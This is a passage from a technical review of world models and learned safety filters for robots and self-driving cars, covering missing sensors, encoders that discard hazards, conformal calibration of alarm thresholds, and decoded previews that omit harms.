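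In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The incident fits neither blind spot, because the car reported its uncertainty about the signals to a person who could have stopped it.

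Investigators can tell the two blind spots apart only if a car records both what its software computed and what it reported to the driver. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles, warns that the United States has no federal requirement to record such data. As a result, critical information about these crashes remains inconsistent and inaccessible to police, safety investigators, regulators and carmakers.

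## What happens when the sensors never reveal the hazard?

In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, at least one sensor had detected the pedestrian before the software lost the information. A robot may also have no sensor that responds to the hazard. Kim and colleagues studied this problem with two tasks mentioned earlier, the pan of wax and the bottle of rice, in which they could add or remove the relevant sensor.

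They distinguish two ways a world model can fall short. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not contain enough information to determine whether the situation is safe now. For example, a colour picture of warm wax does not show how hot the wax is. In a prediction gap, the latent state captures a failure once it has happened, but the model cannot forecast it. For example, a camera can easily detect rice on a table, but not whether an opaque bottle contains any. Either gap can leave a harm out of the forecast.

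### A pan on a hotplate

Operators collected training data by steering a robot arm by remote control through 180 trajectories, in which the arm could only raise and lower the pan. A colour camera and an infrared camera recorded the wax. The software marked a moment as unsafe when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues equate this limit with 72°C, although an earlier version of their paper gave 77°C.

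They trained one Dreamer world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images together. For each model, they built a latent safety filter with two learned parts. A value function estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it takes the safest actions available from now on, and a fallback policy chooses those actions. They trained both parts on rollouts inside the world model of at most 16 steps, or about five seconds of real time.

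In the test, the ordinary controller held the pan over the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted the pan. The filter with both cameras lifted it in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter lifted it in three trials and failed to in the other 17 (85%). With so few trials, the colour-only filter's true lift rate could be between 4% and 39%, but the range for the two-camera filter starts at 80%.

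Late intervention does not explain the failures. On average, the colour-only filter took over at a brightness of 0.59, well short of the limit, though this varied widely. The fallback policy then controlled the arm and usually kept the pan where it was.

A simulation by the same team shows how a policy can learn to do this. A small vehicle drives on a flat surface with a circular hotplate. It warms up on the plate, cools down elsewhere and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulated infrared images, the vehicle's brightness shows its heat. In the colour images, signs of overheating appear only after the vehicle has left the plate.

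Each test began with a cool vehicle standing still on the plate. The filter trained on both kinds of image drove it off the plate before it overheated, while the colour-only filter kept it there. In the colour-only model, a picture of a burnt vehicle can appear only after the vehicle leaves the plate, so a policy that learns to avoid what the classifier marks as failure does best by staying. The project's web page, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, describes this as a policy that avoids seeing failure instead of preventing it.

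A preview from the colour-only model would be reassuring for the same reason. It would show an undamaged vehicle on a hotplate, and the viewer would have to work out the danger from what they already know about hotplates.

### Why accuracy hides the gap

Kim and colleagues wanted a measure that could reveal such a gap before anyone relies on the filter. They froze the image encoder, trained a linear probe to predict the safety label from its output, and estimated how much of the uncertainty about the label the probe removed. The estimate uses an inequality:

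I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q)

Here X is the encoded observation and Y is the safety label. The cross-entropy H(P,Q) is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. It equals the true remaining uncertainty H(Y|X) plus a penalty for the probe's errors. That penalty can't be negative, so only sampling error can make the information estimate too high. The scores below are shares of H(Y).

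| Wax task | Information score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% |

Accuracy overstates how informative a classifier is when one label is much more common than the other. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might well accept the colour camera, which reached 87%. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 rollouts were harmful, so a classifier that calls every plan safe is right 80% of the time and provides no information. The filter that used model A's latent states was right for 91 of the 100 plans, only 11 percentage points better, but those states removed about half of the uncertainty.

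Accuracy also counts a wrong answer the same whether it was given with 51% or 99% confidence, while cross-entropy penalises the more confident error far more. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, corrects for unequal numbers of each but not for misplaced confidence. In the vehicle simulation, predictions from colour images had 86% accuracy, 74% balanced accuracy and an information score of only 0.182.

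The wax scores are based on little data. The team held back 40 trajectories and used 32 to train the probe, four to adjust its confidence and four to compute the final score. The gap between colour and infrared is still large enough to take seriously, but the small gain from using both cameras may be chance.

### A bottle that may be empty

For the rice task, the researchers fitted the robot with a touch sensor that films how a soft surface deforms under contact. They again compared two world models, one that received only colour images and one that also received the touch readings. They counted a spill when more than five grains landed on the table.

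The colour-only model recognised rice on the table but often failed to predict the spill. Each action sequence covered only about a second of motion, so even a short forecast failed when it depended on what was in the bottle.

This gap was also hard to see in the usual summary scores. Kim and colleagues tested both models on 16-step sequences and calculated an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. The colour-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch scored 0.991. These scores imply that the models disagreed on at most about 1% of sequences, probably because most sequences were easy to judge from the picture. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time. In 39% of the disagreements, the colour-only model predicted a safe outcome for a sequence that ended in a spill.

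### Adding the missing sensor

The most direct remedy is a sensor that responds to the hazard, such as the infrared camera over the wax. *Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a low-cost thermal camera to help a robot pick up a hot or a cold bottle on request. The bottles held water at about 60°C and 20°C and looked identical to a colour camera. The robot used no world model and turned images and an instruction directly into movements. The thermal images allowed it to connect the words "hot" and "cold" with the right bottle.

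A thermal camera has blind spots too. Yu and colleagues note that its signal disappears when an object and its background emit the same amount of infrared light. Their camera also displayed relative differences in false colours instead of calibrated temperatures, so its images would not be enough to enforce a limit of 72°C. They added a safety filter, but it covers only the geometric constraints that engineers have modelled, such as the distance between the arm and a box.

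Touch can distinguish situations that look the same from a distance. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot hand around a cup. From the same starting camera image, the predicted video shows the hand lifting the cup if the fingertip sensors register contact, and the cup staying on the table if they don't. Touch also brought the predicted paths of points on moving objects about 33% closer to the real ones on average. The improvement was statistically clear in three of five tasks, including pushing fruit and stacking cubes.

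The planner in that study compared rollouts only with an image of the goal, so touch helped indirectly, by making the predictions more accurate. Success on real robots rose by up to 35% in tasks that involve contact but hardly changed when the robot only had to reach a position. The tests measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it avoided harm.

The extra sensor can improve a preview only if the preview also displays its readings. *FeelWorld* (2026), another model that combines vision and touch, predicts contact and slip as separate outputs alongside the visual forecast. A developer could use these outputs to tell a viewer "the glass will probably slip here" even if the predicted picture showed a firm grip.

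### Thermal images during training only

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera may cost too much, so Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from colour images alone. This approach requires an infrared camera only for collecting the training data.

| World model | Pans lifted | Brightness when the filter took over (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
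| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour in, infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and infrared in | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The third model's filter lifted the pan every time, although its encoder scored only 0.15 on the information measure, about as low as the colour-only encoder. The theory predicts this low score, because a new training target cannot add temperature information to images that don't contain it.

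The filter could still choose the right action, which does not depend on the temperature. In the training data, infrared images showed the wax getting hotter while the pan stayed on the plate and cooling after the arm lifted the pan. This holds whether the wax starts at 60°C or 71°C. A model that has to predict infrared images can learn the effect of each action, and the fallback policy can then learn that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it on the plate.

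The right moment to lift depends on the temperature. If the wax warms by one degree a minute, the arm can wait twelve minutes at 60°C but only one at 71°C. Without temperature data, the filter took over early and at widely varying temperatures, while the filter with an infrared camera usually waited until the wax was close to the limit. Lifting early is acceptable for a pan of wax, but it could make a robot useless for a job that requires food to reach a certain temperature.

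This remedy works when one action is safer for every likely value of the hidden quantity. It would fail for a tank that must not get too hot or too cold, because the safe action could be heating or cooling, depending on the hidden temperature. A predicted infrared image could also mislead a viewer because it would look like a measurement. The model would have inferred it from colour images and past actions, so it could show that lifting helps without showing how hot the wax is now.

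Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the improvement came from a better latent state or from better predictions of what actions do. The score of 0.15 is for the encoder's output, but Dreamer's latent state also includes information from earlier images and actions. The latent state may therefore contain somewhat more information about the temperature than the score indicates.

Researchers use the term "privileged information" for information that is available in training but not in use. *JEPA-x* (2026) lists several recent world models that learn from it in different ways. One of them, *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses it both to shape the latent state and to train the part of the agent that evaluates actions. PIGDreamer clearly outperformed existing methods for safe learning under incomplete observation, so the benefit extends beyond the example of the pan of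 wax.

### Hidden quantities that leave traces

Some quantities that no sensor measures can be inferred from their effects. In the two-coordinate system described earlier, a monitor could calculate the hidden coordinate as long as that coordinate affected the visible one. Wind affects a drone's movement in a similar way. In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that had no wind sensor, although its world model had learned to use the wind as an input. They trained a separate network to estimate the wind from the last 0.6 seconds of the drone's movements and commands.

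In strong wind, the drone completed 39 of 100 obstacle courses when the world model received a wind value of zero. It completed 65 with the true wind and an average of 67 with the estimate, a difference that could be due to chance. The drone's other sensors already provided enough information to replace the missing wind sensor.

An estimate of this kind depends on other inputs being right. When Min and colleagues gave the wind estimator values for the drone's mass and thrust that were off by 10%, the average number of successes fell from 67 to 49. It returned to 67 when the world model received the same wrong values, because the error in the wind estimate compensated for the error in the world model. A version of the estimator trained to tolerate wrong values had more successes than the original when only the estimator received them (56 compared with 49), but fewer when the world model received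 them too.

Colour images show fewer signs of wax temperature, at least until the wax melts. A record of how long the pan had been on the plate would narrow the range of possible temperatures, but only if the robot also knew the starting temperature and the plate's setting.

### Setting an alarm threshold from recorded spills

If the robot has to work without the missing sensor, engineers can still make its filter more cautious through conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold using cases with known outcomes. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills from a full bottle and noted, for each one, the highest spill probability the world model had predicted during the action sequence that caused it. They wanted a threshold that would let through at most 12% of spill-causing sequences.

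The calculation needs only the ranking of the recorded probabilities. With n recorded failures and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest probability, where

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

For 50 spills and α = 0.12, this gives 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, so k = 6. The robot may carry out an action sequence only if its predicted spill probability is below the sixth-lowest recorded value, and otherwise the arm stops.

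This works because, if a 51st spill arises in the same way as the other 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the spill only if its probability is among the lowest six, which has a chance of 6/51, or 11.8%. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

The threshold came out at 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. A robot with the colour-only model therefore has to stop whenever the predicted spill probability reaches 2%, because the model had predicted so little risk for several of the recorded spills. The team then ran 50 trials for each combination of model and bottle:

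| World model | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters missed seven spills in 50 trials, close to the six that the target allows. The colour-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so it limited spills by refusing most pouring motions, much like refusing plans at random under model B in the earlier example. The filter with touch allowed more than three times as many harmless pours, though it still blocked 40% of them. Calibration limits how often the robot acts on a false forecast, but the robot still refuses some safe actions because it lacks information.

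The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means the recorded cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. A different bottle or a new way of pouring can violate this assumption. The filter can also violate it, because its interventions bring the robot into situations the recordings may not contain. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their own filter has this problem if the calibration data include no recovery movements.

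Part of their method avoids the assumption by using adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a safety margin as the robot runs. After each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one encoded from the new observation. If the two differ by more than the margin, the margin tends to widen. Otherwise, it can shrink. The filter then judges the proposed action by the most dangerous latent state within the margin. If the margin can grow freely, the share of steps where the error exceeds it must approach the chosen target, however the data are generated. With Cao and Bansal's settings, that share is within 1.7 percentage points of the 20% target after 1,000 steps.

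In the car simulation, the camera images showed that the car was moving faster than predicted on the slippery patch, so the margin widened and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. With the wax, a colour-only model could predict every colour image correctly while the temperature rose past the limit, so the margin would stay narrow. Adaptive calibration can correct errors that appear in the observations, but an estimation gap may produce no such error.

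Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all kinds of failure. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, one filter with a 2% target accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, but 15% of those hazardous only because of a block that its latent state hardly registered. Collisions with the walls were common and easy to predict, which kept the average low. A manufacturer could report a correct overall miss rate for a robot that misses one type of accident far more often than that.

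Low miss rates also require many recorded failures. The formula gives no usable threshold unless k is at least 1, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. Eight spills are enough for a 12% target, but a target of one in a thousand requires 999 recorded failures. Engineers can spill rice that often, but they can't injure people to collect data. They would have to rely on simulations or staged tests, which may not be exchangeable with real accidents.

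### Hazards nobody has thought to measure

Kim and colleagues knew from the start that the wax might overheat, so they used an infrared camera, which supplied both the safety labels and the extra training images. The camera would not have revealed a cracked handle or harmful fumes from the pan. The rice experiment likewise depended on someone recognising spills as failures and recording 50 of them.

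The information measure has the same limit, because Y must stand for a particular harm, and a high score for one harm does not imply a high score for another. The measure can show that a colour camera is inadequate for detecting overheating, but it cannot identify other harms to check.

Engineers can sometimes label outcomes without knowing their cause. If a cooking robot ruined some meals and not others, they could test how well its sensor data predicted which meals were ruined. A low score would suggest that the data lacked an important quantity, although a weak probe could produce the same result. The engineers still wouldn't learn from the score that they needed to measure temperature, and the robot would already have ruined many meals. Kim and colleagues note that gaps are harder to find outside controlled experiments like theirs, and that the best way to supply missing safety information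 remains unclear.

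## What happens when the sensors reveal the hazard but the world model discards it?

A better sensor doesn't help if the encoder drops what the sensor records. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, every camera image showed a block that the ball could hit, yet moving the block hardly changed the planner's latent state. The developers had trained the encoder on an objective that it could meet almost as well without representing blocks, although they had not designed it to ignore them.

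Training adjusts an encoder to reduce an error, so the encoder reliably keeps information about a hazard only if leaving it out noticeably increases that error. The size of the increase depends on whether the developers measure the error in pixels, rewards or predicted latent states.

### Small hazards in a large picture

Dreamer models learn partly by reconstructing the camera image. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) writes their objective as the sum of an image term, a reward term and a term that compares the latent state with the model's forecast of it. If the model assumes equal Gaussian noise in every pixel, the image term amounts to the squared error in brightness, summed over all pixels.

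An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, so a hazard that covers four of them accounts for about 0.1% of the pixels in the error. Suppose the hazard differs from the floor behind it by half the brightness range, and the decoder paints floor over it. The error grows by

4 × (1/2)² = 1

Now suppose the decoder draws the hazard but makes the whole image too bright by 1/64 of the range, which few viewers would notice. The error grows by

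4,096 × (1/64)² = 1

Correcting a faint error in the overall shading therefore reduces the training loss as much as drawing the hazard does. The forecast term can also discourage the model from encoding the hazard, because it penalises information in the latent state that the model could not have predicted. Encoding an object that appears suddenly increases this penalty and reduces the image term only slightly.

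Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-Dreamer* that large backgrounds dominate the learning signal at the expense of small objects that matter for the task. They tested this by shrinking important objects in standard control tasks. In one, a jointed arm had to reach a target shrunk to a third of its usual size. Their model, which has no decoder, learns by matching the latent state to features of the encoded image while keeping those features from duplicating one another. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on the standard tasks and substantially better on the tasks with shrunken objects.

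However, the shrunken objects determined the reward, which both models also learn to predict. Training would do less to preserve information about a small hazard that doesn't affect the reward. Removing the decoder also removes the ready-made preview, so developers may have to choose between a latent state that keeps small objects and one that comes with image previews.

The background can matter too. *Dreaming* (2020) describes "object vanishing" in Dreamer, which lost small objects and thin poles. The version it proposes, which learns without reconstruction, kept the objects. But in a running task, pictures decoded from that version's latent states lacked the chequered floor pattern, which the model needs to estimate the runner's speed.

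### Harms that leave the reward unchanged

MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn information useful for predicting rewards and values. An encoder trained this way can drop a hazard that never changes the reward, as in the pan robot example, and more recordings of the same task would not change this.

The encoder may still keep information about such a hazard by accident, for example because the same visual features help predict the reward. Many harms also affect the reward indirectly, as when a crash damages the robot and reduces its later rewards. DreamerV3 also predicts whether an episode will continue, so a harm that ends the episode affects what the model learns. The model is most likely to discard harms to others that neither reduce the robot's reward nor end the episode.

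Engineers can lower the reward each time a particular harm occurs, such as when a kitchen robot breaks a cup. The encoder then has to keep whatever helps predict breakages. But someone must detect the breakages in the training data, and the penalty does not cover other harms, such as a scratched floor or a frightened cat.

### Latent states that are easy to predict

In a JEPA model, the encoder produces the latent states that the predictor has to match, so training can reduce the error by making those states easier to predict. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Bisim* that an encoder can do this by keeping information about static backgrounds. Wallpaper, for example, stays the same from one frame to the next. If it also differs between recordings, the latent states vary enough to satisfy the training term that penalizes identical latent states.

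Their remedy is to place situations close together in the latent space if they develop in similar ways, even if they look different. This made planning more robust to changed backgrounds, but it could also remove visible signs of danger. For example, a pan slides the same way over a glowing hotplate as over a cold one, so the latent space could lose the difference between them.

LeWorldModel may already be fairly insensitive to such signs. Maes and colleagues suddenly changed the scene and measured how far the model's predictions differed from the next encoded image. The difference rose significantly in all three test environments when objects jumped to random positions. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

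Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that the encoder can also discard movements that a robot must control. An unstable mode is a direction in which small deviations grow unless something corrects them, such as the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. One of their examples has an unstable coordinate u and a stable coordinate s. With a as the action and a prime marking the next time step, they evolve as

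u′ = 1.25u + a

s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a

The observation consists of six numbers from which both coordinates can be calculated. Suppose the encoder nevertheless keeps only z = s/σ, where σ is the spread of s in the training data. The predictor can then use

z′ = 0.85z + (0.6/σ)a

and its error is zero, because s never depends on u. The other part of the objective, which LeWorldModel also uses, asks the latent states to follow a standard bell curve. If s follows a bell curve in the data, z meets this requirement exactly. Both parts of the objective are at their minimum, however the developers weight them, and u is missing entirely. Left uncorrected, a deviation in u of 0.01 grows to about 0.9 in 20 steps and about 8 in 30.

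A controller that uses only these latent states cannot reliably correct the deviation. As in the earlier two-coordinate system, two starting points that differ only in u produce the same latent states. The controller therefore chooses the same actions for both and can bring at most one to rest.

The proof shows that training could end in such a state, not that it usually does, so Toso and colleagues trained a model with a single latent number on this system. The unstable direction it learned was far from the true one, and the resulting controller failed. In their data, the starting values of s had a spread of 0.3 and those of u only 0.01. They consider this realistic because a carefully operated robot rarely records large deviations, which can leave training data with little variation in the dangerous variable.

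The evidence from camera images is more mixed. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, a controller that relies on the model's behaviour near the upright position failed all ten trials when the model was trained with the standard objective. A planner that searched through action sequences and kept replanning succeeded in all ten with the same kind of model. The latent state had evidently kept enough information about the pole, though the simpler controller could not use it. However, planning failed with a simulated two-legged walker. Planners using models trained with the standard objective moved it forward by less than 0.7 metres on average, compared with 14.4 metres for a planner that used the true simulator.

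Toso and colleagues replaced the bell-curve requirement with action reconstruction, in which another network must infer the actions taken between an initial and a later latent state. The network can't recover the actions if the encoder gives their different outcomes the same latent state. With this objective, the simpler controller balanced the pole in all ten trials, and the walker covered 9.15 metres. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, Toso and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction in which the actions can move the system within the chosen number of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover things the actions cannot move, such as a concrete post.

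### High reward with poor forecasts

Developers often judge a world model by how well the robot performs its task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a stricter standard. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions once it has received enough observations:

- **Consistent dynamics:** predicting forward from a latent state gives the same result as carrying out the action and encoding what follows, so pred(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁.
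- **Sufficient state:** two situations have the same latent state only if their true states are the same.

The encoder that keeps s and drops u meets the condition on dynamics perfectly but fails the condition on the state. For a particular harm, the condition on the state is stricter than safety requires, since a model could safely merge situations that differ only in the colour of the curtains. But meeting this condition would protect against harms nobody had specified in advance.

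To test the dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a rollout from the first observation of a recorded episode and feed in the recorded actions. After H steps, they compare the predicted latent states ẑ with those encoded from the real observations, across many episodes:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

The researchers' measure, latent rollout consistency, is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model that has discarded everything hard to predict can still score highly, so they also trained probes to recover positions and velocities from the latent states.

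One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. It trained each model separately on camera images and on the true physical state, with four training runs for each combination. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even when their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. For a larger TD-MPC2 model, which learned 30 tasks from physical states, reward did not correlate with rollout consistency across tasks. In several of its walking tasks, reward was close to the maximum while consistency was close to zero.

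TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor rollouts because it also learns which actions tend to work and how valuable a situation is, and it replans from new observations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned without these learned outputs, using only the predicted states. Models trained on physical states still earned about 900 points on both swing-up tasks, but models trained on images earned only about 550 with the pendulum and 400 with the pole. A robot's record of completed tasks is therefore weak evidence that a preview decoded from its rollouts resembles what will happen.

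Much of the difficulty came from velocity. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the model has to infer its speed from several images. The probes' position errors were 0 to 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, while their velocity errors were 3 to 22%. This matters for safety because an approaching object's speed often determines whether it will collide with something. When the researchers supplied the true velocities for the pole on the cart, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%. DreamerV3 did not benefit, possibly because the part of the model that predicts forward never received the velocities directly.

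An input can also contain information in a form that is hard to learn from. In another test, LeWorldModel received the five numbers that describe the cart and pole, scrambled in a fixed, reversible way. The model could handle one layer of scrambling but failed at the task with two or more, although the input still contained everything it needed.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This is too sweeping for the models trained on physical states, since LeWorldModel solved the pole task from those states with 99.9% consistency after 30 steps. Elsewhere, they describe the results more cautiously as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. Low consistency also doesn't show whether the encoder lost the information or the predictor misused it, and none of the tasks contained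 a hazard unrelated to the reward.

### Three ways to use safety labels

In a maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues tested whether safety labels can restore information about a hazard that the sensors reveal but the world model discards. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. A filter checks each proposed action and brakes if the predicted risk is too high.

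Mootz and colleagues compared filters that used the labels at different points:

- **Frozen latent:** the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier trained on the labels reads its latent state.
- **Joint training:** the world model's objective includes an extra term for predicting the labels, and the classifier reads the resulting latent state.
- **Separate encoder:** a second encoder learns from the labels alone, and the classifier reads its output of 20 numbers. The world model stays unchanged.

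The planner used the original world model in every case. That model learned through next-latent prediction and action reconstruction, the combination that Toso and colleagues recommend, but it still discarded information about the block. This is consistent with their theorem, because pushing the ball does not move the block.

To compare the latent states before training any filter, Mootz and colleagues sorted the recorded actions into cells. Each cell contains actions of a similar kind taken from similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action:

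overlap = safe actions in cells that contain a hazard / all safe actions

A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in that cell. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

This measure is strict, because a single hazard makes a whole cell count toward the overlap. In the earlier example with 100 rollouts, both groups contained harmful plans under model A and under model B, so the overlap would be 100% for both models, even though model A's latent states removed half of the uncertainty about the harm and model B's removed none. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every cell held only one action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the measure is useful only for comparing latent states at the same resolution.

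To build the filters, Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent state and used conformal calibration with a target of missing at most 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Frozen latent | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
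| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The filter on the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions because the encoder's output showed where the block was. It could refuse a push towards the block and allow the same push when the way was clear. The filter on the frozen latent had to treat the two scenes alike. In 484 pairs, it refused the action in both scenes, blocking a safe action each time. In the other 116, it accepted the action in both scenes, allowing a hazardous action each time.

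The separate encoder's advantage came only partly from keeping the block. For comparison, Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the true state from the simulator, including the block's exact position, and it refused 25.9% of safe actions. The separate encoder had less information than the simulator but seems to have encoded it in a form the classifier could use more easily. Its advantage was largest when the permitted miss rate was low. At 0.2%, it refused 28% of safe actions, compared with more than 64% for the other two designs. At 20%, all three refused about 4%.

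Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. One possible reason is that the ball's position and velocity already predict collisions with the walls, so the label loss could fall a long way without the model encoding any information about the block. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. The separate encoder also used a different type of network, and Mootz and colleagues trained the joint version only once, with a single weight for the label loss. A larger weight might have preserved information about the block.

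Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. In the 109 episodes where the block did not cut the ball off from its goal, the planner reached the goal 72% of the time both without a filter and with the separate encoder's filter. The rate fell to 39% with the frozen latent and 32% with joint training, mostly because those two filters stopped the ball before it arrived. Across all episodes, the separate encoder reduced contacts with the block from 11% to 1% and contacts with the walls from 37% to 6%. The other two filters allowed wall contacts in at most 1% of episodes, but stopping the ball also prevents wall contacts. The 2% target does not strictly apply to these runs, because the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions rather than the planner's choices.

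The separate encoder does not change the preview. The planner still uses the original latent state, as would any decoder attached to it, so the preview would look practically the same wherever the block stood. A viewer could watch the ball roll freely to its goal in the preview and then see the real ball brake for no visible reason. The filter would not give the planner any information about the block either, so the planner could propose the same blocked route again.

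Developers could display the filter's prediction next to the picture, for example as "collision likely". This would not identify the obstacle, because the labels recorded only whether the ball touched something. A decoder would also need the camera image or the separate encoder's output to draw the block. But the separate encoder would have learned to keep only what helps predict contact. If the block were hot enough to scorch the ball from a distance, the encoder would not learn from the contact labels to keep the block's temperature, even if the camera showed it glowing.

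## Do generative models know about failures that their output does not show?

In the maze experiment, the encoder lost nearly all information about the block. When a model represents a harm but does not report it, the information is lost later, in the decoder or the display.

### How decoders and displays lose information

A decoder trained afterwards on average pixel error can leave out a thin cable for the same reason an encoder can. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object as details that are visually small but critical for decisions.

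When an object is missing from a decoded picture, a viewer can't tell from the picture which component lost it, as with the ball in MuZero's pictures of Breakout. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) froze a world model, trained a decoder on it and decoded its rollouts. The scenes contained distractors, which are objects that play no part in the task. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the distractors were almost completely missing from the predicted frames. In a lifting task, some were missing and others appeared in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to the decoder inventing them. A robot arm can hit distractors too, so a viewer would need to know whether space that looks empty in the picture is actually empty.

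Testing the decoder separately helps show whether the decoder or the world model caused a strange picture. *LePlanner* (2026) reports that its decoder for a simple navigation task reproduced unseen images almost perfectly, so strange pictures from a rollout probably come from the world model. For the T-shaped block, the decoder's error was only 3.7 times lower than the error from always drawing the average image. That was enough to locate the block, but the paper warns against treating blur as evidence about the world model.

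A preview can also omit a harm because it shows only one of many possible futures. Suppose a model generates a different video of the same plan each time, and a glass breaks in 10% of them. A set of eight videos would then omit the breakage 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and a viewer would have to watch 29 videos for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developers generated several videos and displayed the most successful one, the preview would almost never show the breakage.

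Objects can disappear for part of a preview too. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a predicted video in which a robot arm carries an object to a basket. The object is absent from about step 28 to step 40 and then reappears in the basket, so a viewer could not see whether it hit anything during those steps. The latent state may have represented the object throughout, or the model may have put it in the basket because such recordings usually end that way.

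A display omits anything it has no symbol for. If a car's screen can show only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, it looks the same with or without oil on the road, even if the planner predicts that the car will skid. Someone would have to think of this hazard in advance and add a symbol for it, because even a better decoder could not show the oil without one.

### What a good image score establishes

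Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well a decoder can recover images from LeWorldModel's latent states. They had added a second predictor that looks several steps ahead and gives the planner intermediate goals. To check this predictor's output, they froze the world model and trained a decoder to turn each 192-number latent state into a 224-by-224-pixel image. They trained the decoder to minimize squared pixel error, first on latent states encoded from real images and then on predicted ones as well.

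Their main score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is measured in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

The decoder scored 36.89 dB on encoded latent states and 33.08 dB on predicted ones, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.4% and 2.2% of the brightness range. The pictures preserved the main shapes and the position of the pushing tool. Caselli and colleagues conclude only that a complete loss of visual information is unlikely to explain the planner's failures.

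The scores do not show that the decoder draws every small object. Suppose an image is perfect except that it omits a hazard of 6 by 6 pixels, which differs from its background by half the brightness range. The mean squared error is

36 × (1/2)² / 50,176 = 0.00018

which gives 37.5 dB, better than the decoder's average on real images. A developer who cares about a particular hazard has to measure the error on that hazard.

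The scores also come from recorded actions, while a plan preview shows actions the planner chose. When the planner in *Mind the Gap* searched freely for intermediate goals, the decoded pictures of those goals were diffuse and often matched no position the block could reach. At medium distance, the planner completed 39% of tasks with its own intermediate goals and 73% with goals from real recordings. A decoder can therefore score well in validation and still produce poor pictures of the plans that people would have to approve.

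### Running a video generator backwards

Developers train the whole of a video generator to produce video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such models contain information about physical plausibility even when their videos violate physics. Implausible videos make dangerous previews. If an obstacle vanishes halfway through the video, the robot appears to pass safely through a place where it would actually hit the obstacle. Physical implausibility is still different from harm, since a car crash is physically possible.

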